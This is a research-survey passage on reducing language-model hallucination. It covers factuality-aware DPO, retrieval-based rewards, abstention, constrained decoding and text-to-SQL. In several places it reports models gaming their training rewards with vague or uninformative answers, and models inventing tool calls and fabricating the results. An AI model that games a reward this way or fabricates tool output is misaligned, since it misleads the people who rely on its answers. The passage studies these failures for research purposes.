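Chaduvula and colleagues start from an existing set of about 80,000 preference pairs and repair it. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini assigns the labels. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The team also had a language model insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers to make more hallucinated ones. The final set has 45,000 pairs:

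| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Hallucinated | 20,000 |
| Factual | Factual | 15,000 |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | 10,000 |

The other change is a factuality margin, which subtracts a constant λ from m whenever the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not:

loss = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh)), where Δh = h_l − h_w

For the other pairs, Δh is 0 and the loss is ordinary DPO. Each pair's gradient is proportional to a weight, σ(β(λ · Δh − m)). With β = 0.1, the weight of an ordinary pair starts at 0.5 and falls below 0.01 by the time m reaches 50. For a pair with Δh = 1 and the recommended λ of 100, the weight starts at almost 1 and is still above 0.99 at m = 50. F-DPO therefore keeps separating true answers from false ones long after DPO would have nearly stopped. Since the weight cannot exceed 1, raising λ further soon makes little difference,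 and Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results for values from 50 to 100.

They tested seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on held-out prompts from the same collection. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
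| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, though by less than a point in Qwen2.5-14B. F-DPO produced a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven, but it raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 9.8% before training to 11.6%. The paper still claims consistent improvement over both standard DPO and the original models. The rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 answers. With a test that small, the changes in the two Gemma models under F-DPO may be due to chance.

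The team also tested swapping and the margin separately on five of the models. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone lowered DPO's rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone lowered it to 3.2%, and both together lowered it to 0.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone did slightly better than both together. In all five models, swapping lowered DPO's rate to about the model's rate before training or below it, which suggests that badly ordered pairs caused most of the harm. The margin may also reduce this harm, because an unswapped, badly ordered pair has Δh = −1 in the formula and so has little effect on the model when λ is large.

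A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a model could score better by learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts, including its mistakes. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of outputs (r = 0.8), but they don't measure factuality alone. When a user asked for help bypassing a government agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the DPO model's compliant answer 1 for factuality and the F-DPO model's refusal 9.

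Results on other prompts are mixed. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, F-DPO had a higher hallucination rate than the untrained model in three of seven cases, again with GPT-4o-mini judging factuality. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice questions need no judge, provides better evidence for F-DPO. Qwen2.5-14B picked the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

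### Rewarding an answer only when nothing contradicts it

F-DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, most of which other models wrote. Chen and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from its current mistakes. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

1. They select real user prompts that call for facts, and save up to ten relevant web pages for each.
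2. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt.
3. For each answer, a search program picks the eight most relevant excerpts from the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with the excerpts. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.
5. The GRPO algorithm updates the model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original.

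A graded reward, such as the share of claims that the pages support, is easier to exploit than a binary one. If one of five claims is false, the answer scores 0.8. Adding 15 trivial but true claims raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the error, but the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on the graded reward increasingly made vague, general statements that are hard to get wrong.

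They compared the methods on Qwen3-8B. The table below shows the share of false claims for biographies and for WildHallucinations, a second test with long answers. It shows the share of wrong answers for PopQA and for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
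| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% |
| Graded reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% |

The paper's introduction gives the fall from 76.2% to 45.8% as the result for long answers in general, but those figures are for biographies alone. The average across the two long-answer tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but these are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

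DPO and the graded reward both relied on the share of supported claims, so the gap between them comes mostly from learning from fresh answers. For long answers, this improved results more than switching to a binary reward, which made almost no difference on WildHallucinations. The switch mattered more for the smaller Qwen3-4B. On short questions, the binary reward was much better than the graded one.

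Judge bias is less likely to have affected these results than those for F-DPO, because different models supplied the training rewards and did most of the judging in the tests. Qwen3-32B supplied the rewards, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models did most of the judging, and GPQA needed no judge.

However, the reward can miss errors about private data because an answer earns 1 if nothing contradicts it, even when nothing supports it. An invented figure for the company's Q3 sales would earn 1 because no web page contradicts it. Using the company's invoices as the saved pages would help with single amounts, but no single invoice contradicts the false claim that North's 2,150 was the highest total. To catch that error, the checker would have to add up the orders itself.

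### Fewer false claims, shorter answers and more abstentions

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it gets more facts right, makes fewer claims or declines to answer more often. Chen and colleagues report enough detail to distinguish these causes. Training with the binary reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims fell from about 21 per biography to 5. If the model had dropped claims at random, only about 4 correct ones would have remained. Training clearly removed false claims selectively, but it didn't increase the number of correct ones.

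On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstentions. Chen and colleagues give the share of wrong answers and the accuracy on the questions that the model attempted, from which the other shares follow:

| Test | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA | After | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | Before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
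| GPQA | After | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Training eliminated more than half of the model's wrong answers on PopQA, but also about one in eight of its correct ones. It did not erase the model's knowledge. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess instead of abstaining, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly above its scores before training.

The model trained with the binary reward also kept its other abilities. The average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming was 61.6 before training, 62.2 with the binary reward, 61.2 with DPO and 59.6 with the graded reward. Most of the loss under the graded reward came from open-ended chat, where the AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, it fell to 53.9. The team's rule was to stop training when any of the ten scores had dropped by more than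 10%. Because the team partly relied on these scores to choose which version of the model to test, the scores may somewhat overstate how well the model kept its abilities.

### How much to reward an abstention

*TIAR* (2026) lists two other, older ways to teach abstention: training on examples in which "I don't know" is the right response, and preference training in which the model learns to choose that response over other answers. According to *KARL* (2026), both need a large amount of carefully prepared data. Reinforcement learning needs less, but if only correct answers earn a reward, it encourages guessing for the same reason that ordinary test scoring does.

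One remedy is to give abstentions a reward *a* between 0, the reward for a wrong answer, and 1, the reward for a correct one. Like a penalty for wrong answers, this sets a confidence threshold, because the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values of *a* reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

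*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search before answering, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question instead of using a single value of a. Its method first estimates how often the model answers the question correctly when it is not allowed to abstain. The reward is a value that depends on this estimate, minus a penalty that changes during training.

The binary reward of Chen and colleagues is an extreme case, with a = 1. An abstention contradicts no web page, so it earns as much as a correct answer. A model optimized only for this reward would never risk an answer. The KL penalty prevents this. Because the rewards are equal, the formula for P* above multiplies the probabilities of a correct answer and an abstention by the same factor. Ideally, training keeps the original balance between them and makes only wrong answers less likely. When the penalty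 was too weak, Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers.

Training can also get stuck when every answer that GRPO samples for a question is an abstention, or every one is the same wrong answer, because the model then gets no reward signal to change its response. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) argues that when training penalises errors, abstention can remove both this signal and the restraining effect of the KL penalty.

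Liu and colleagues object more broadly that training a model to say "I don't know" hides its ignorance without reducing it, and may make the model "lazy". This fairly describes the PopQA results, since the model learned no new answers. But a company that can send unanswered questions to an employee may accept more abstentions in exchange for fewer false answers.

### Models that invent tools

A model can also lack a tool it needs to answer. For example, if it is asked for a company's sales total but has no access to the sales database, it may write a call to a tool named "get_sales" and then make up the result. The invented total will look as though a program had computed it.

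Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested this with requests that each required one of 296 tools. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the tool was missing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools by reinforcement learning, once without written reasoning and once with it, and then applied DPO to the model that reasons. The last column shows the average reward on ordinary tasks, where the right tools are available.

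| Training | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training the model to reason before acting doubled its reward, but the model then nearly always responded as if it had the missing tool. Training only on mathematics problems, without tools, also made such responses more common. An explicit instruction not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

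For DPO, Yin and colleagues used training pairs in which the preferred answer admitted that a tool was missing and the rejected answer invented one. They also included pairs in which the tool was available and the preferred answer used it, so that the model would not simply learn to refuse. After DPO, the model still lost nearly half of the reward it had gained in earlier training, and it invented tools more often than before any training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One DPO run on one model is weak evidence for that, and Chen and colleagues reduced hallucination with little or no loss, though on different tasks. The size of the problem also depends on the model. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B invented tools in only 5.4% of cases when no tools were available, but it failed in 56.8% of cases when it had an irrelevant one.

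### Whether training makes the figures right

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that training on financial text or on arithmetic made a model less careful with numbers. Their study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate example answers and is never shown a rejected one. It therefore doesn't test DPO, but it shows what a model can learn from examples full of figures.

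One study compared three versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023: the original, one trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and one trained on those examples plus 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculations. Each version summarised 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. A program flagged every summary with a currency amount that it could not trace to the text.

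| Texts | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real filings, no amounts | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Real filings, with amounts | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| All | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

(The abstract gives 98% for the last model, but the paper's tables give 90.8%.)

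The fine-tuned models had learned to include revenue, growth and cash flow in a financial summary, even when the text did not give them. Half of the summaries from the model trained on calculations contained "USD 1011 million". One real text gave a 142% rise in data centre revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%, but the model trained on financial writing reported revenue of 1.3 billion dollars and growth of 13%.

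Including amounts in the text reduced the hallucination rate of the model trained on financial writing from 96.7% to 69.2%. The model also trained on calculations did not benefit, with rates of 90.0% without amounts and 91.7% with them. Li and Liu conclude that numeracy training makes hallucination worse, but their detailed results support a narrower claim. The whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts, and on real filings the model with numeracy training did slightly better than the other fine-tuned model.

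Li and Liu also checked whether the larger training set had caused the increase by training another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing. Its rate was lower, at 64.6%, but it repeated the same sentence on synthetic texts, which left it little room to invent anything. It is therefore a poor control for those texts, where the increase occurred. The program that flagged amounts was also imperfect. Li and Liu attribute the original model's 35% rate on real filings to amounts it had copied correctly, so the fine-tuned models' rates on those filings may be too high as well. The results for texts without amounts are more reliable, since any currency amount in those summaries must be invented.

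Numeracy training improved arithmetic, but not to a useful level. On 50 financial calculations, a model trained only on calculations got 32% of the answers within 1% of the true value, up from none, but only 6% exactly right.

Neither Chaduvula and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether preference training helps a model copy or total the figures in a supplied table. The nearest evidence is from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Chen and colleagues used to check for side effects. Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% before training, 90.8% after DPO and 93.4% after training with the binary reward. Training for factuality therefore had little effect on the model's arithmetic, and even the best version got about one problem in fifteen wrong.

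Even perfect training would not guarantee correct answers, because wrong answers would keep some probability, which we can calculate with the formula for P*. Suppose the North answer starts out three times as likely as the South answer, as in the DPO example, and South earns a reward of 1 and North 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal model gives North about once for every 7,300 times it gives South. This low rate applies only to one question about one quarter. The orders will be different in the next quarter, and a model that has learned to answer such questions with "2,250 of 6,200" may repeat those figures, as the financial models repeated their 1,011 million.

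Preference training is better suited to teaching a model how to respond than to teaching it specific figures. A company could mark as preferred the answers that use the sales table when the prompt contains one, and the answers that ask for the table when it does not. Li and Liu suggest this kind of training but did not try it. Pairs that compare a right total with a wrong one are harder to justify, because labeling them requires computing the right total, and a program that can do that could answer the manager directly.

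## Forcing the output to fit a schema or grammar

Suppose another program will store the answer to the manager's question and needs it in this form:

`{"region": "South", "total": 2250}`

This is JSON, a common text format for structured data. A model will often write it correctly, but it may add an introduction, put the total in quotation marks or write it as 2,250. Any of these can stop the program from reading the answer. Training makes such mistakes rarer, while constrained decoding prevents them by blocking, at each token, any continuation that would break a given grammar or schema. The schema here requires exactly two fields: a region, which must be North, South or East, and a total, which must be a whole number.

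### How constrained decoding works

A program called a grammar engine runs alongside the model. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe what happens for each new token:

1. The engine updates its state, which keeps track of where the output stands in the grammar.
2. It works out which tokens may come next and builds a mask that marks every token as allowed or blocked.
3. The model computes its scores for all tokens as usual.
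4. The engine applies the mask, and the system picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. The process repeats until the system picks the token that ends the output.

The state has two parts because a token may cover only part of a word. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Parser Already Knows* that the parser tracks completed pieces of the output and the lexer tracks progress within an unfinished piece. After `{"region": "`, the parser's state shows that a region must follow. If the model then writes the token "So", the parser's state stays the same, but the lexer's state now permits only "uth", as one token or several.

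Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the effect of the mask on a token t as

P_C(t) = P(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is blocked

where P(t) is the model's own probability for the token and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Dividing by Z, or renormalising, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. Here are some made-up probabilities for the region, assuming that each name is a single token:

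| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| North | 45% | 53% |
| South | 35% | 41% |
| East | 5% | 6% |
| West | 10% | 0 |
| All others | 5% | 0 |

Z is 0.85. The model can no longer answer West, but the odds of North against South are still 9 to 7, so if the wrong one of those two was more likely before the constraint, it still is.

The next characters, up to the colon after "total", are the same in every record. Some engines insert such text without running the model for each token. This helped the Guidance engine produce function-call records at 6.4 milliseconds per token in tests by Geng and colleagues, compared with 15.4 without constraints. The model then writes the total. After the first digit, the engine allows only another digit or the closing brace, and after the brace, only the end of the output.

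Unlike training, a mask can rule out a token completely. It effectively sets the token's score to minus infinity, so the token's probability is exactly zero.

### What the guarantee covers

If the engine has no bugs, every completed output will parse and obey all the constraints the engine supports. The system can still fail to produce a usable record in several ways.

The system may stop before the record is complete, since developers normally limit the number of tokens. If the limit falls after `"total": 22`, the closing brace is missing and the record will not parse. A program that repaired it by adding the brace would store a total of 22, even if the full number had more digits. Long text fields and numbers without an upper limit make truncation more likely. Nguyen and colleagues cap the integer at ten digits in one of their schemas.

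A schema can also force the model to answer when it should abstain. If the model has no sales table, the schema above gives it no way to say "I don't know", so the mask forces it to choose a region and make up a total. A developer can prevent this by allowing "unknown" as a region and an empty value as a total. Some commercial services instead return a refusal outside the record, which the receiving program must be able to handle.

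Finally, the engine may not support every rule in the schema. Most engines accept schemas written in JSON Schema, a standard language with a large and growing set of features. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software, and tested six engines on most of the collection. The table shows the share of schemas each engine accepted, then the share for which it produced a valid record.

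| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 90% | 100%, 65% | 100%, 13% |
| Guidance | 98%, 96% | 90%, 86% | 60%, 41% |
| XGrammar | 100%, 93% | 91%, 79% | 69%, 28% |
| OpenAI | 89%, 89% | 30%, 29% | 9%, 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the GitHub schemas but almost always produced a valid record when it accepted one. Geng and colleagues infer that the company supports only the features it can enforce reliably. XGrammar accepted far more of the large schemas but produced valid records for fewer than half of those it accepted. The figures are not directly comparable, because the open engines ran with a small Llama model and OpenAI's service used its own model. Timeouts also counted as failures.

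An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is the most dangerous, because the developer gets no warning. Geng and colleagues tested engines for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. XGrammar also blocked some valid records in five categories, and Guidance in seven.

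These results date from early 2025, and newer versions may do better. But a perfect score on simple schemas is weak evidence of performance on complex ones. The safest course is to check each finished record with a separate validator, an ordinary program that takes very little time to run.

### Valid records with wrong answers

The record `{"region": "North", "total": 2150}` obeys every rule in the schema. It is also the answer of a model that overlooked order O5.

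In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured the form and content of outputs separately. Chavan gave five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters 14 tasks, such as copying a receipt into a record. Without constraints, the models produced valid records for 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two constrained-decoding engines, every record was valid.

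Some of the content improved too. The constraint made two models write the prices on a receipt as correct numbers instead of text such as "$4.98". But it could not supply what a model left out. One task required a web search and an email, but its schema required only one action. Qwen3-0.6B left out the email with and without constraints. Llama-3.2-1B included both and received full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring checked that the field existed but not what it contained.

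Chavan concludes that the remaining content errors depend on model size, but the evidence is thin. With XGrammar, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.943 out of 1, the lowest of the five, and its whole shortfall came from the search-and-email task. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites a larger comparison, of 22 models, in which content errors also persisted in valid records, but prompt style mattered more than model size.

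A developer can move some checks into the schema, but others need the data or a calculation:

| Rule | Can a schema or grammar enforce it? |
|---|---|
| The region is North, South or East | Yes |
| The total is a whole number of at most ten digits | Yes |
| Every order has a customer, a quarter and an amount | Yes |
| The customer on each order exists | Only if the schema lists every customer number |
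| No two orders have the same number | No, a database should check this |
| The regional sums add up to the total | No, a program should add them up |
| The total includes every Q3 order | No, a program should compare it with the orders |

The rule about existing customers is a foreign key, which requires a value in one table to match a key in another. Listing C1 to C4 in the schema works for four customers, but a company with thousands would have to rebuild the list whenever it gained a customer. The list also cannot ensure that the model picks the right customer. If the model assigns O5 to C1 instead of C3, the record is still valid, and North comes first with 2,600 of 6,200, or 41.9%.

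Constrained decoding has the same limits when a model writes database queries. In 2021, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau applied it to SQL, the standard query language, in a system called PICARD. As the model writes a query, PICARD parses the unfinished text and rejects any of the model's likely next tokens that cannot lead to valid SQL. Its strictest setting also checks table and column names against the database. That setting would reject a query that adds up a "Revenue" column in the company's orders table, because the column is called "Amount". It would still accept a query that wrongly includes the Q2 order and so doesn't answer the manager's question, because the query is valid SQL.

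### Do constraints make answers worse?

Nguyen and colleagues trace much of the concern to a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that models reasoned worse inside a JSON record than in ordinary prose. This can happen if the record begins with the region, because the model must then choose one before it has added up any orders. A common remedy is to put a "reason" field first, but the model must then reason inside a JSON string.

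Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format. Adding the mask lowered accuracy further, to 55.7%, but raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. About three-quarters of the accuracy loss therefore came from the request for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study that found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

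Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that a suitable mask cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Let Y be the correct answer, written in T tokens. Its probability under the mask is

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Z₁ to Z_T are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. None of them can exceed 1, so P_C(Y) is at least P(Y). In the made-up example, the probability of South rises from 35% to 41%. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, which would not be true if the developer had left South off the list of regions.

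In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format also counts as wrong. Suppose the model would write the total as 2,250 without the constraint. After the 2, the engine blocks the comma, so the model must choose a digit or end the number. It may continue with 250, but it may also produce a different number. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that would have written 89,000 and ends up with 890000. A program that deleted commas would have read the unconstrained answer correctly. The theorem still holds, since the mask makes 2250 more likely, but the company may get fewer correct totals than it would with free text and a more tolerant program.

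In experiments, the mask usually raises accuracy a little. Geng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks and found that all four open engines matched or beat free output. Guidance did best, gaining about three percentage points on each task. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and then a model put the result into JSON. The mask raised average accuracy for all six Qwen models they compared this way, by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

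Their largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly four letters for four names. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) likewise found that a grammar built from each request's schema worked significantly better than one that enforced only JSON.

The placement of the reasoning affected scores more than the mask did. With constraints on in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.6% when it reasoned freely before filling in the record and 77.0% when it reasoned inside the record. Five of the six models scored higher with free reasoning. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 73.5% with free reasoning and 78.4% with reasoning inside the record.

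The finding that masks do little harm has exceptions. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), the first-attempt accuracy of a large open model, Hermes-4-405B, fell from 92.5% with plain JSON to 35.0% with constrained output. Averaged over all the models tested, constrained output was two to three points less accurate on the first attempt for three of the four types of record, but its final accuracy was higher for all four. The constrained runs also used about half as many tokens on the simplest records, so the two conditions probably differed in more than the mask.

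Overall, the evidence favours letting the model reason in prose and constraining only the final record. Developers should still compare both versions on the model they plan to use, because an average loss near zero can hide a failure as large as Hermes's.

### How masking distorts the model's preferences

A mask blocks tokens that have no valid continuation, but it ignores how likely the valid continuations are. Özgü and colleagues show the effect with a grammar that accepts 17 of the 32 five-digit strings of zeros and ones, namely 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model gives all 32 strings the same probability, preserving its relative probabilities among the valid strings would give each a probability of 1/17.

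With a mask, the model picks 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, because both are allowed. If it picks 0, the mask forces four more zeros. The string 00000 appears half the time, and each of the other 16 strings appears 1/32 of the time.

| String | No constraint | Mask | Model's own preferences among valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 10110 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

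These figures also fit the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since the mask makes no valid string less likely than it was without constraints. But it still leaves 16 of the 17 strings with about half the probability they should have.

Grammar-aligned decoding corrects this by multiplying each candidate token's probability by c, the probability that the model, continuing freely after that token, will finish with a valid output, and then renormalising. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines c and calls it expected future grammaticality. For a first digit of 0, c is 1/16, because only one of the 16 continuations is valid, and for a first digit of 1 it is 1. The products are 1/32 and 16/32, which renormalise to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

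For a real grammar, there are too many possible continuations to calculate c exactly. ASAp (Park et al., 2024) estimates it from repeated samples, starting with estimates that are too high and lowering them whenever a sample reveals a dead end. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) argues that ASAp still distorts the results because it draws each sample with a mask. The paper's method draws samples without a mask, discards the invalid ones and uses them to avoid the same dead ends later. This preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs exactly, but it can take many attempts to get a valid sample.

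Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor of c for each grammar. They have the language model write 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record which are valid. The predictor learns from the parser state, lexer state and next token. Measured by KL divergence, it brought the model's output on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, and about ten times closer than ASAp, which by these averages did worse than the masking it was supposed to correct. The predictor took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

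Such a correction would change little for the manager's record. The model can complete the record about equally well after any of the three regions, so c is nearly the same for each, and a model that gives North the highest probability will still do so. The distortion matters more for queries and programs, where an early token can commit the model to an unusual structure.

### Databases designed by language models

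Constrained decoding makes the output fit a schema, but somebody has to design the schema first. In two studies from 2026, researchers asked language models to design whole databases. The models could write valid designs, but these often contained unrequested tables and links or lacked ones that users needed.

In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models written requirements for 757 databases and compared the results with existing designs. They scored tables, columns, keys and foreign keys separately. Foreign keys were the hardest, and no model's F1 score on them exceeded 0.27 out of 1. They call an element hallucinated if it does not appear in the existing design.

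They then replaced the requirements with exhaustive descriptions that GPT-5.4-mini had written from the existing designs. The table shows how two models performed with each kind of input on 239 databases, most of them from open-source software:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, requirements | Claude Sonnet 4.6, full description | GPT-5.4-mini, requirements | GPT-5.4-mini, full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
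| Tables (F1) | 0.530 | 0.964 | 0.465 | 0.961 |
| Keys (F1) | 0.345 | 0.957 | 0.255 | 0.951 |
| Foreign keys (F1) | 0.263 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.934 |
| Hallucinated elements | 59.8% | 2.4% | 65.1% | 2.5% |

Much of the 60% hallucination rate reflects details that the requirements left open. A model that calls a table "clients" when the existing design has "customers" is counted as having invented a table, and there may be several good ways to organise the same data. The full descriptions supplied both the missing details and the expected names, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that these models can reproduce a complex structure from a complete description.

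Félix, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling*, tested whether database designs by GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3 met the users' needs. They wrote three increasingly complex sets of requirements for a system that controls access to a hospital, and scored the designs against a checklist. A script checked that the designs had the right form, but no design met all five criteria for completeness. The best average on those criteria was 33.3%. Having GPT-5.1 check and correct its own design raised its overall score from 59.0 to 65.4 out of 100, at more than twice the cost. With only three sets of requirements from one hospital, the differences between models and prompts were not statistically significant.

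Qwen-3 tended to leave out things the hospital needed, while GPT-5.1 tended to add things nobody had requested. In one design, Qwen-3 merged physicians and nurses into a single employee table, which left no place for their separate professional licence numbers. GPT-5.1 linked each visit to a hospital department and also directly to a hospital, even though the department already determines the hospital. The database could then record a visit to hospital A in a department of hospital B.

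The company's sales database could have the same flaw. Each order already gets its region from its customer, but a model might also add a region column to the orders table. If somebody then entered North for order O5 while customer C3 remained in South, every record would still be valid. But a query using the order's region would return North as the top region, with 2,600, while one using the customer's region would return South, with 2,250.

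## Letting a database or program compute the answer

Once the company's orders are in a database, a language model no longer has to add them up. It can translate the manager's question into a query and leave the calculation to the database. Researchers call this text-to-SQL. The query for the regional totals could be:

```sql
SELECT customers.region, SUM(orders.amount) AS total
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.customer
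WHERE orders.quarter = 'Q3'
GROUP BY customers.region
ORDER BY total DESC
```

The JOIN line matches each order with its customer, the WHERE line keeps only the Q3 orders, and the GROUP BY line makes the database add up the amounts separately for each region. The database returns South with 2,250, North with 2,150 and East with 1,800. Dividing 2,250 by the sum of the three gives South's share, 36.3%.

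### What becomes certain and what does not

If the database software works correctly, it returns the exact result of this query on the data in the tables. It tests every order against the WHERE condition, so it cannot miss O5 the way a model reading seven invoices can. Anyone who reruns the query on the same data will get the same totals.

The guarantee does not extend to whether the query expresses the manager's question. If the model leaves out the WHERE line, the query still runs without an error message, but it includes the Q2 order O6 and returns North with 4,150. Other small mistakes also produce reasonable-looking answers:

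| Mistake in the query | Result |
|---|---|
| None | South, 2,250 of 6,200 (36.3%) |
| No quarter filter | North, 4,150 of 8,200 (50.6%) |
| Quarter filter on the regional sums but not on the overall total | South, 2,250 of 8,200 (27.4%) |
| Average order instead of the sum | South, 1,125 |
| Number of orders instead of the sum | All three regions tied with 2 orders |

Constrained decoding would allow all of these queries because they are valid SQL. Even a correct query gives a wrong answer if the amounts extracted from the invoices are wrong.

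Some mistakes are hard to spot even for a person who reads the query. Several common databases drop the fraction when they divide one whole number by another, so 2,250 / 6,200 gives 0. SUM skips empty cells, so if the amount for O5 is blank, South's total is 1,800 and North comes first.

### How well models calculate on their own

The worse models calculate on their own, the more a database helps. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models did very well at addition and averages, but multiplication and division were much harder unless they reasoned at length first. Without that reasoning, no model got more than 60% of the significant digits correct, on average, before its first mistake. On the hard operations, models used between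 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out that commercial services ran one anyway, so they treat the results as an upper bound on the models' unaided ability.

Addition also becomes unreliable when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 additions for each length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

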